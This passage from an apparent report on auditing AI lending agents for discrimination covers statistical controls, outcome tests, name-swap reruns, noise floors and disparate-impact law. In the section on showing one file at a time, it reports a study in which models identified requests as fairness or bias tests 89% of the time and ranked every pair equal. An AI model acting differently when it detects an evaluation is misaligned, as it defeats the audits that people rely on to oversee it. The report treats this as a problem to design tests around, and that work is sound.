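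Adjusting for differences between applicants can greatly change the measured gap in refusal rates. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential data on US mortgage applications. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. The study controlled for credit score, debt ratio, loan-to-value ratio and other risk factors, as well as the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems used by government-backed mortgage programmes, which don't consider race. With these controls, the gap between Black and white applicants fell to two percentage points, and the gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants fell to about one. An earlier study of lending in the early 1990s, also with detailed controls, had found a gap of about eight points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

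Even the remaining gap may not all be discrimination. The automated systems were less likely to recommend minority applicants than white applicants with the same recorded finances. Since the systems ignore race, their recommendations presumably depended on something missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. The unexplained gaps were also larger at stricter lenders and close to zero at the least strict ones, as one would expect if stricter lenders applied tougher standards to a risk factor the researchers couldn't see.

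Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. The agent's refusal of applicant D, in the previous section, was of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that some of the lenders' refusals on these grounds could reflect unequal help with completing the application.

### Choosing the controls

Leaving a real credit factor out of a test can make an agent look biased when it isn't. Suppose the agent approves 90% of applicants with ample savings and 60% of the rest, whatever their race. If two-thirds of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants have ample savings, the agent approves 80% of white applicants and 72% of Black applicants. Without data on savings, an auditor could mistake this gap for racial bias in the agent's decisions.

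Controlling for the wrong factor can hide a real gap. Now suppose the two groups have equally steady incomes, but the agent rates each applicant's income stability and labels two-thirds of white applicants stable and only 40% of Black applicants. It approves 90% of those it rates stable and 60% of the rest. The approval rates are again 80% and 72%, but this time the whole gap comes from biased ratings. If the auditor controls for the rating, the gap disappears and the agent looks fair.

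The numbers are identical in both cases, so no statistical test on these data can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know where each variable came from. The table gives a starting point for a disparate-treatment test.

| Factor | Control for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score from a credit bureau | Yes | The agent didn't produce it |
| Debt ratio recalculated from documents, by one method for everyone | Yes | It avoids the agent's choices about which income to count |
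| Debt ratio from the agent's memo | No | The agent may have counted income unequally |
| Savings listed on the application | Yes | The applicant supplied the figure before the agent acted |
| Documents missing on arrival | Yes | They can affect the decision legitimately |
| Documents missing at the end | No | The agent may have asked only some applicants for them |
| Loan product | Usually | Leave it out if the agent steered applicants towards products |
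| Agent's ratings and summaries | No | They are part of what the audit is testing |
| Neighbourhood | Only if policy makes it relevant | It can stand in for race, so show the results with and without it |

Controls that suit a test for disparate treatment may be wrong for disparate impact. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) repeats an argument by the legal scholar Ian Ayres about the employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school diploma, which excluded many Black workers. Controlling for diplomas would have shrunk the estimated racial gap, but the question before the Court was whether the company could lawfully require one.

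After fitting a model, OCC examiners may read a sample of files to look for data errors and factors the model left out. They add a factor only if it comes from the bank's policies and arises systematically. If they can't add it, they consider how closely it correlates with membership in the protected group and how strongly it affects decisions. The handbook warns them not to dismiss a statistical result solely because of what they found in the files. This is good advice because anyone who reads enough refused files will find a few with unusual weaknesses.

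Agents also read letters and other text, so some relevant facts may not appear in a spreadsheet. An auditor can still calculate how important a missing factor would have to be to explain the gap in approval rates. In the savings example, ample savings raised the approval rate by 30 points and were about 27 points more common among white applicants, which produces a gap of about 8 points (30% of 27). A missing factor that raised approval by only 10 points would have to be 80 points more common among white applicants to explain the same gap. A bank that attributes the gap to the letters should be able to show that they differed that much between the groups.

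Jung and colleagues propose another way to choose controls. They use all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk, and then compare decisions for people with similar estimated risk. A factor therefore counts only as far as it predicts risk. They also test how sensitive the result is to missing factors. They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police and found much larger racial gaps in weapon searches than a standard regression did. For lending, the risk estimate requires data on who repays, which creates problems discussed below.

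### Testing many decisions and model versions

An overall approval rate can hide gaps at particular steps. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency and found no significant difference between women's share of registered jobseekers (51.5%) and their share of those hired (49.8%). But its analysis of separate stages found gaps between men and women in shortlisting, with ratios of 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

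Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among about four million job applications screened by one company's algorithms. The algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, the same as in the mortgage example. When the researchers tested each position separately, 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough data had both a ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap.

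Some of those results were probably due to chance, because so many positions were tested. The same would happen with an AI agent. The table of decision points earlier in the report has twelve rows, so testing each for five protected groups would take 60 tests. Even if the agent were perfectly fair, about three would be significant at the 5% level.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor ranks the results by p-value (the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance), starting with the smallest. With 60 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 × 1/60, or about 0.0008, the next at most 0.05 × 2/60, or about 0.0017, and so on. The auditor reports the last result on the list that meets its limit, along with every result ranked above it. When Bommasani and colleagues applied this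 correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%.

They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much legally, because an agency can choose to investigate only the positions that look bad. A bank could treat its corrected results as findings and the rest as leads for file review. It should also choose its most important tests before looking at the data, so that nobody can hide an inconvenient result among 59 trivial ones.

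Combining decisions from several model versions can hide which version caused a gap. Suppose four versions of the agent each decided a quarter of the 2,400 applications. All four approved 80% of white applicants, but they approved 78%, 79%, 77% and 54% of Black applicants. The overall gap is still eight points, but most of it comes from the fourth version. The bank needs to find out what changed in that version and review the applications it refused.

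The standard error also depends on the claim. For a claim about how the bank treated last year's applicants, the bank has 2,400 observations, one per decision, and the gap is 3.3 standard errors. For a prediction about the next version of the agent, it has only four observations, one per version, and they vary so much that the average gap is about 1.3 standard errors. Analysts often cluster the standard errors by version, but the usual formulas are unreliable with so few clusters. Listing the gap for each version is simpler and more informative.

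An agent might also have decided some files differently on another run. The standard error already accounts for this variation if it is independent across decisions. The next section explains how to measure it directly.

### Comparing how loans turn out

Regression can't control for a factor that nobody recorded. The economist Gary Becker suggested looking instead at what happens after the decision. If a lender holds Black applicants to a higher standard, those it approves should repay more often than approved white applicants. This outcome test appeals to auditors of AI agents because they can use it without knowing everything the agent considered.

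The test can mislead because it compares average borrowers, while discrimination affects those near the approval cutoff. Jung and colleagues give an example in which white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance. Its Black borrowers repay more often, 99% against 95%, so the test suggests discrimination against Black applicants, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

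Researchers call this problem inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can make outcome tests misleading in practice. The paper's alternative test jointly estimates each group's risks and the standard applied to that group, but its results depend partly on the model's assumptions, as Jung and colleagues point out.

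In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) suggest combining the outcome test with a plain comparison of approval rates. They prove that, under one assumption, if a group is approved less often and its borrowers repay more often, the lender is holding that group to a higher standard. In the mortgage example, the approval rate for Black applicants is lower. If the 288 Black borrowers also repaid more often than the 1,600 white borrowers, that would be good evidence of a double standard. If they didn't, the test would be inconclusive.

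The assumption is roughly that creditworthiness is equally hard to judge in both groups. Gaebler and Goel found that it approximately held in data on lending, education and criminal justice. It might fail for an agent that interprets some applicants' documents more accurately than others', for example because those applicants write more fluent English.

Outcome tests also miss the people who never got a loan. In the example, the agent refused 112 Black applicants and 400 white applicants, and the bank won't learn whether they would have repaid. If the agent had refused one in ten qualified Black applicants at random, the remaining Black borrowers would repay as often as before, so the test wouldn't detect the discrimination. Credit bureau records may show how some refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but those who found another lender are probably not typical of everyone refused.

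The inconsistency of AI agents might help auditors identify marginal borrowers. If an agent approves an application in about half of its reruns, the applicant is close to the agent's threshold, and the original decision was partly luck. An auditor could compare repayment across groups among only these borrowers, which is much closer to the comparison Becker proposed. However, the bank would need many such borrowers and a copy of the agent that made the original decisions.

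Another difficulty is that repayment results arrive late. Someone who takes out a three-year loan in December 2026 won't finish repaying until late 2029, and by then the bank will probably have replaced the agent several times. Missed payments in the first year are an earlier but cruder sign of whether a borrower will repay.

Outcome tests work faster for checks on customers. Suppose an onboarding agent asks customers to prove where their money came from, and this reveals a genuine problem for 20% of the British customers it asks but only 5% of the Nigerian customers. The bank would have these results within weeks, and they suggest that the agent asks Nigerian customers on weaker grounds. The averages can still mislead. Someone other than the agent should decide what counts as a genuine problem.

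### An outcome test on 79,251 loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually detailed outcome test on a US online lending platform. An automated system made all approval and pricing decisions without human involvement. The researchers had repayment records for 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and all the risk variables the platform's model used. They estimated race with BISG and sex from first names.

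The researchers combined each group's loans into one stream of payments and compared the groups' annual rates of return instead of their repayment rates. A lender can charge riskier borrowers more, so if it prices risk accurately, it should earn about the same return on each group even when one group defaults more often. Comparing returns therefore avoids much of the inframarginality problem.

| Group | Average interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
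|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers on average, but they also defaulted more often, and the higher rates didn't fully make up for the extra defaults. Black borrowers therefore got favourable prices relative to their actual risk, even though a simple price comparison would have suggested that the platform disadvantaged them. Men also got favourable prices for their risk, while women paid more than their risk justified.

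Caution about risk does not seem to explain the gaps. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer groups, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform aimed for higher returns from them. The researchers also tested whether these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. They used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan originally requested, and the gaps remained.

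The best explanation was that the platform's model misjudged risk. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers built a substitute model from the same variables, without race or sex. The substitute model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would, but was accurate for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, and for men. The platform's actual prices also supported this explanation, because among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

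Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected these errors but barely improved its ranking of individual borrowers by risk. The chance that it would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. Approval rates, however, would have fallen by about three percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and risen by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

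Lenders can't lawfully make this correction, because using race or sex to set a price is disparate treatment. They can look for other information that explains the difference in risk, but the researchers don't know what that information would be or how easily a lender could collect it. Ignoring race and sex can therefore conflict with charging people according to their risk. The correction would have helped women but made credit more expensive and harder to get for Black applicants, a group that fair lending law was written to protect.

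The evidence is good, but it comes from one platform and relies on estimated race and a substitute for the real model. The test covers only pricing and can't detect unfair refusals. It needs only each borrower's group and payments, not a complete list of what the agent considered, so it would suit an AI agent that sets interest rates.

Coots and colleagues argue that such pricing gaps could count as disparate impact under ECOA, but they wrote before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. While the new rule stands, ECOA would probably let a lender keep overcharging women in this way if it didn't intend to discriminate, but forbid it from using their sex to correct the price.

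## Rerunning the agent with one detail changed

Statistical tests on real decisions can't rule out that the applicants differed in some way nobody recorded. To eliminate that possibility, the auditor reruns the agent on the same file with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. If the answers differ by more than the agent's normal variation, the changed detail must be the cause.

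The agent refused applicant A from the file comparison, who is Black, over a debt ratio of 44.1%. Suppose the auditor restores the version of the agent that decided the file and runs it 100 times under A's own name, then 100 times under various names common among white Americans. The agent approves the application in 30 of the first 100 runs and 80 of the second. At most 20 of the 70 refusals under A's name would have happened anyway, so the name made the difference in at least 50 of them, or 71%. The name was therefore more likely than not the reason the agent refused A, which also bears on whether the bank owes A a remedy.

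To measure bias across many files, the auditor works out how often the agent approves each file under each group's names, then averages the differences:

$$\hat{\Delta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar a_{i,c}-\bar a_{i,p}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of files, and $\bar a_{i,c}$ and $\bar a_{i,p}$ are the shares of runs in which the agent approves file *i* under control-group and protected-group names. Each file is equally strong under both sets of names, so differences in creditworthiness between files cancel out.

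The method is much older than language models. Fair housing groups have long sent out pairs of testers with similar backgrounds and needs but of different races, to see whether a broker or lender treats them alike. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how enforcement against racial steering has relied on such pairs. In a version for employers published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés. Those with names common among white Americans drew about 50% more calls than those with names common among Black Americans. Two human testers never behave identically, so tests that use them are less exact than a rerun.

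### What a changed name can show

A rerun measures how the agent responds to one signal in one setting. It can't detect the effects of real differences between groups. An agent that ignores recent second jobs, as in the earlier example, may disadvantage women, but changing a man's name to a woman's won't change its decision, because it ignores the second job under either name. Reruns also miss the effects of group differences in savings, neighbourhoods and credit histories, which may reflect past discrimination. A bank's agent could pass every rerun while its real approval rates differed by eight points between groups. Reruns are therefore mainly a test for disparate treatment.

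Names can suggest immigration status and social class as well as race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models about the names in their experiment without showing them any application. One model rated the Hispanic names as foreign-born 70% of the time and the other 100%, against at most 10% for the white and Black names. An agent that penalises Hispanic names may therefore be reacting to supposed immigration status. This explanation would hardly help the bank, since guessing someone's origin from a surname comes close to national-origin discrimination, which ECOA also forbids. Social class is harder to deal with because ECOA doesn't protect it. The auditor can choose names with a range of class associations in each group and check whether the gap remains among names of similar class.

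Removing names from the agent's input may not prevent discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés. Several models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites research on nine open-weight models which found that a résumé's prose revealed a person's group even without identifying details. A loan applicant's letter could also reveal their group.

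An auditor may not think of every detail worth changing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates part of the search, using tasks that include 2,500 invented loan applications. It looks for details that change a model's decisions but never appear in its output, and corrects for the number of details it tries. A different decision might be legitimate if the detail is an applicant's neighbourhood, because changing it also changes what the home is likely to be worth.

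### Choosing files and names

A name can change the outcome only if the decision is a close call. Morla and colleagues labelled their invented loan files as clear approvals, borderline cases or clear refusals. Claude Haiku approved 94% of the borderline files and even 36% of those labelled clear refusals, which left little room for a name to matter. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, approved 56% of the same borderline files, which makes it much easier to test. An auditor can find suitable files by running each candidate file ten times with the applicant's initials in place of the name, and keeping those that the agent approves between two and eight times. To test document requests, the auditor would instead keep files on which the agent sometimes asks for more documents.

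The test setting should be as close as possible to the bank's own. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions worked well in hiring decisions when the prompts were short and simple. When they kept the same instructions but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in interview rates for one open-weight model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Simple tests can miss such gaps, so a bank should test its actual prompt, policy and tools together rather than rely on a vendor's results for the underlying model.

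For a full agent, the new name has to appear everywhere in the file, including pay slips, email addresses and signatures. If the form has the new name and a bank statement still has the old one, the agent may treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud. A rerun also mustn't order another credit report or email a customer. To prevent this, the auditor can connect a copy of the agent to a closed test system that returns the saved results of the original tool calls. But under the new name, the agent may make a request that it didn't make originally and that has no saved result. The auditor should write replies to likely requests in advance and use the same ones for every name.

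An auditor needs many names for each group. If the agent's average score varies between names of the same group with a standard deviation of two points, then with five names per group this variation alone gives the gap between two groups a standard error of about 1.3 points ($\sqrt{4/5+4/5}$), however often the auditor repeats the runs. With 30 names per group, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. Morla and colleagues used five names per group and found that leaving out one name could change their measure of spread by up to 3.3 points on a 100-point hiring scale.

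The auditor should also show the agent one file at a time. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rank identical applications that differed only in the applicants' names. The models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers instead mixed applications of varying quality and balanced the names across them over many rankings, the models volunteered that it was such a test only 2% of the time. An agent that ranks applications, for example to decide which to process first, needs this second kind of test.

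### Measuring the noise floor

Running the agent on the same file repeatedly shows the noise floor, which is how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls randomness, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Morla and colleagues sent one model the same request three times at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

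It's easy to make the mistake of comparing this floor with a figure based on more runs. Suppose an auditor tests a file with names from six groups, such as white, Black and Hispanic men and women, and measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The auditor then runs the identical file twice and measures the difference. The first figure will normally be larger even if the agent ignores names, because six runs have more chances than two to include an unusually high or low score.

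To see by how much, let *F(x)* be the chance that a run scores *x* or lower. A point *x* lies between the lowest and highest of *k* scores unless all *k* fall on the same side of it. The chance that it lies between them is therefore $1-F(x)^k-(1-F(x))^k$, and adding up these chances along the whole scale gives the expected spread:

$$E[R_k]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-F(x)^k-(1-F(x))^k\right]dx$$

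For two runs, the expression in brackets simplifies to $2F(1-F)$, and for three runs to $3F(1-F)$. Three groups therefore produce exactly 1.5 times the spread of two runs, whatever the distribution of scores. For six groups the ratio depends on the distribution. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.128σ for two runs and 2.534σ for six:

$$\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]}=\frac{2.534\,\sigma}{1.128\,\sigma}\approx 2.25$$

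If two identical runs differ by four points on average, the highest and lowest of six groups' scores will differ by about nine points by chance alone. Approvals have the same problem. If the agent approves a file half the time, two runs agree 50% of the time, but six runs all agree only about 3% of the time. An auditor could report that the agent "changed its decision" for at least one group on about 97% of such files, even though the agent might be fair.

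Morla and colleagues found the error in their own earlier draft, which had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. The fix is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six runs of the identical file. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 were above the noise floor under the faulty comparison and ten under the corrected one. In most of those ten, the model barely varied, so the floor was close to zero and the ratio meant little.

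Spread is also a poor measure of a small, consistent bias. If an agent scores Black women one point lower on every file while its scores vary randomly by five, the spread will hardly change. To detect this bias with a randomisation test, the auditor calculates each group's average score, then shuffles the group labels within each file thousands of times, recalculating the averages each time. If only ten shuffles in 10,000 produce a gap between groups as large as the real one, the real gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

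Morla and colleagues found that a test with 12 files, each run three times per group, would detect a shift of half the noise standard deviation only 48% of the time. Using 36 files raises that to 97% and takes 648 runs for six groups. They paid about $2.20 for 1,080 calls to Claude Haiku. A full agent costs more per run, but the cost is unlikely to justify a small test.

### Checking that the test can find bias

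Before trusting a test that finds no bias, the auditor should plant a bias of known size and see whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in rankings of medical cases. Their method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a planted disparity of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They acknowledge that their planted tests work reliably only for disparities of 0.25 or more, which are larger than the effects in dispute.

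Changing the recorded answers tests only the statistics. A better check for an agent is to instruct a test copy to be slightly stricter with, for example, applicants whose surnames begin with M. If the audit misses this bias, the name may not be reaching the step that makes the decision.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the main comparison, the numbers of files, names and runs, and the smallest gap that would matter. Morla and colleagues changed one rule after starting, to avoid counting overlapping data twice. The change reduced the number of significant results from six to four. They disclosed it, and it seems reasonable, but a bank could pick whichever rule made its agent look better.

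Every name should also appear on the same mix of files. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, rewording the instructions changed the racial gap by 0.01 points on a five-point scale when measured on shared applications. The effect had seemed to be 0.32 points because the groups had seen different applications.

### Experiments on lending decisions

The best-known early experiment found a large bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) added a stated race and an invented credit score to real mortgage applications, then asked language models for a decision and an interest rate. GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap rose to about 13 points for applicants with low credit scores. Telling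 the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points. These results are now mainly of historical interest because lenders no longer use these models and would not normally state an applicant's race in the prompt.

Later tests, which used names, mostly found no clear difference in lending.

| Study | Files and signal | Models | Lending result |
|---|---|---|---|
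| Bowen and colleagues | 1,000 real mortgage applications, race stated | GPT-4 Turbo in the main test | Black applicants approved 8.5 points less often |
| *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* | 1,500 invented mortgage pairs, 15 names per race | Gemma 3 12B in the main test | Approval rates of 27.27% for white names and 27.13% for Black names |
| Morla and colleagues | 12 invented loan files, names from six groups | Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B | No consistent difference under any of five prompts |
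| Vohra and Ravikiran | The same 12 loan files, 40 names from eight groups | Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | No planned comparison significant after correction |

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, but completed the lending tests on only two. For Claude Haiku, changing a white man's name to one from the most affected group changed the approval decision on one or two of the 12 loan files. Without repeated runs, this could easily have been mistaken for discrimination. But the interest-rate tiers the model assigned varied less across groups than expected from the noise floor. The only consistent group differences were in four of the 34 reported results, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

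Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about the same three tasks, asking the models to rate, decide or rank. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Their study and *AgentFairBench* support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on the same 12 loan files. If those files leave little room for bias, both studies would miss it.

None of these lending experiments tested a full agent, one that opens documents, queries a credit bureau and waits for the applicant to reply, so they provide little evidence about such agents. In *AgentFairBench*, every condition is a single call to a model. One prompt asks the model to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Another lets it request more information, but the experiment never provides any.

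### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models, which developers have trained, with varying success, to avoid discrimination. Some may now overcorrect. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. ECOA protects white applicants and men too, so an auditor should test for gaps in both directions.

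The choice of signal matters at least as much. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, whether to convict invented defendants. It convicted speakers of African American dialect about three percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, it convicted Black defendants about 15 points less often than white ones. Testing only dialect would therefore have led an auditor to the opposite conclusion from testing only stated race.

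The result of a rerun can depend on which signal of race or gender the auditor changes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several signals and found that a test using only one disagreed with the majority of signals about which group did better in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. A bank should therefore test the signals its agent actually receives, usually names, addresses and the applicant's own writing, and report the results for each separately. To test writing, the auditor can prepare two versions of the same letter in different dialects and have independent readers confirm that both contain the same facts.

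Context can also create or reverse a gap, as in the hiring experiments. Samad and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance asked seven older models to recommend places to live. When they added details such as a budget or a wish for a walkable area, more of the models typically steered buyers by race. The pattern differed between cities, so a bank that lends in several regions should test files from more than one.

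The effect of the test's format is less certain. An earlier experiment on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce this reversal in hiring, lending and triage, and didn't find it. They found that applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured on rankings. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

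When the true effect is close to zero, some small tests will show a gap in one direction by chance and others will show a gap in the opposite direction. The surprising results are more likely to attract attention.

### Bias before the final decision

Agents can treat people differently even when the outcome is the same. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied simulated hiring committees in which several agents with different roles assess a candidate, debate and vote. They recorded 311,494 cases using three models. Final hiring rates often differed little, but the earlier steps differed more. With one model, the agents' private notes contained signs of bias for 94% of candidates with a career gap, compared with 32% of those without one.

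When a single agent handled the case, it requested investigations of white and Black British candidates at nearly the same rate, above 87%. When a committee of agents running the same model handled it, the rates were 30.5% for white candidates and 35.7% for Black candidates. Testing the model alone would have missed this difference. Morla and colleagues also cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents, in which the group showed a bias that couldn't be traced to any one agent.

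The agents only said what they wanted to investigate, and nobody carried out the investigations. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their measures may need adapting for other fields. Still, their approach suits lending well. An auditor can rerun the bank's whole workflow and compare how often each agent asks for another document, counts a second job or refers the file, as well as who gets the loan.

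Rerunning the agent with one detail changed can also help to correct bias. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a general reminder to avoid bias slightly increased their overall measure of unfairness. Instructions aimed at the steps where they had found bias reduced that measure by 72%, while the hiring rate fell by less than two points.

### Tests inside the model

Some researchers look for bias in the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. A language model reads an application by turning the text into long lists of numbers and transforming them through a series of layers. Researchers can run many paired applications, find the average difference in these numbers between white and Black names, and then add or subtract that difference while the model is deciding, a technique called activation steering. If the decision changes, the model's internal representation of race is connected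 to its judgment of credit.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* reran a model on mortgage applications with the applicant's name changed. The model's ordinary decisions were almost identical for white and Black names, but steering its internal activations for approved white-name applications towards the Black-name pattern turned nearly all of the approvals into refusals. Steering in the opposite direction rarely turned refusals of Black-name applications into approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5, steering had the most effect on decisions about Black applicants, so the direction of this asymmetry is not the same in all language models.

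Cyberey and colleagues found a similar contrast in credit scoring. Changing the stated sex in 1,000 German credit profiles altered Llama 3.1's predictions of bad credit by less than one percentage point, but steering the model's internal representation of gender produced a five-point difference, with men rated as worse risks.

Both papers conclude that testing a model's answers alone is not enough. Their evidence is suggestive, but steering can push a model into states that no real application produces. In the mortgage experiment, turning nearly all the approvals into refusals took a push 40 times as large as the average difference between names. A refusal under those conditions doesn't show that the model would refuse a real applicant because of race. But Cyberey and colleagues found that when they added stronger indirect clues about gender to the files, the results of ordinary tests moved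 closer to the steering results. An auditor can therefore treat a worrying internal result as a reason to test more signals, such as dialect or club memberships, on realistic files.

Steering requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank normally has only for open-weight models. With it, the bank can also try to remove a bias. Karvonen and Marks moved the models' internal signals for race and gender to a neutral midpoint, which reduced every gap in their hiring tests to less than 2.5 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The bank would need to do its own reruns again afterwards, since a lending agent may behave differently.

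### What a null result allows an auditor to say

Like a test on actual decisions, a rerun with too few files may miss a real gap. Before the rerun, the auditor therefore chooses the smallest gap that would matter, say three percentage points, and afterwards checks whether the confidence interval excludes a gap that large. Intervals from −1 to +2 points and from −4 to +6 points both include zero, but only the first excludes a three-point gap.

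Vohra and Ravikiran compared their lending results with those of the charitable-aid experiment, which had found an advantage of 0.090 points for Black applicants on a five-point rating scale. Their data rule out a rating effect that large in lending for the models and files they tested. They can't rule out a ranking effect of the size found in the charitable-aid experiment, because its largest ranking penalty was 0.067 places and their lending test could exclude only penalties above 0.132.

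The choice of files matters as much as the confidence interval, because a small gap across all files can hide a large one among borderline applications. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, the decision differed in 22 of the 1,500 mortgage pairs, with the white name approved in 12 and the Black name in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point in favour of Black applicants to three-quarters of a point against them. If only 150 of the pairs were close enough to the margin for a name to matter, all the bias would have to occur among those 150, and the same data would be compatible with a gap there of up to 7.5 points against Black applicants.

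If a sound test finds no meaningful gap, a bank could reasonably report, for example: "On 200 marginal mortgage files, with 30 names per group, this version of the agent showed no gap in approval rates between Black and white names larger than two percentage points." The bank would need separate tests to make claims about document requests, older applicants or the next version of the agent.

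## Testing neutral policies for disparate impact

Controlled reruns can't detect a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others, such as one that ignores all second jobs started in the past year. The auditor also has to ask whether the bank needs the rule. The Fair Housing Act still makes this a legal question for mortgages, and some state laws do the same for other loans.

### The three steps

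HUD's rule under the FHA, in the eCFR's *Discriminatory effect prohibited* (the eCFR is the US government's online collection of federal regulations), divides the question into three steps and assigns the burden of proof at each:

1. The plaintiff or the government must prove that a practice caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The lender must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. It needs evidence for this, and a speculative reason won't do.
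3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Suppose a plaintiff shows that a bank's policy of ignoring income from recent second jobs lowers the approval rate for Black applicants more than for white ones. The bank might answer with records showing that borrowers often lose such jobs within a year and then miss payments. The plaintiff might reply that the bank could screen out most of that risk and refuse fewer people by asking for six months of payslips.

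The burdens of proof could change if HUD withdraws the rule, as it has proposed. The Supreme Court has not settled who must prove what, and it declined to take up that question in *Inclusive Communities*, as HUD (2023) noted when it last reissued the rule. In that case, the trial court ruled against a Texas housing agency because the agency hadn't proved that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The appeals court reversed because HUD's rule put that burden on the plaintiff. A bank's own audit should work through all three steps, whoever would have to prove them in court.

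A gap in approval rates alone doesn't satisfy the first step. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to point to a policy and show that it causes the gap. The Court feared that without this "robust causality" requirement, companies would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits over gaps they hadn't created. It added that a one-time decision, such as where to put a single building, may not be a policy. A claim can also fail if federal law left the defendant little choice. For example, if a federal rule barred the bank from counting recent second jobs, the bank would have a good argument that its agent didn't cause the resulting gap.

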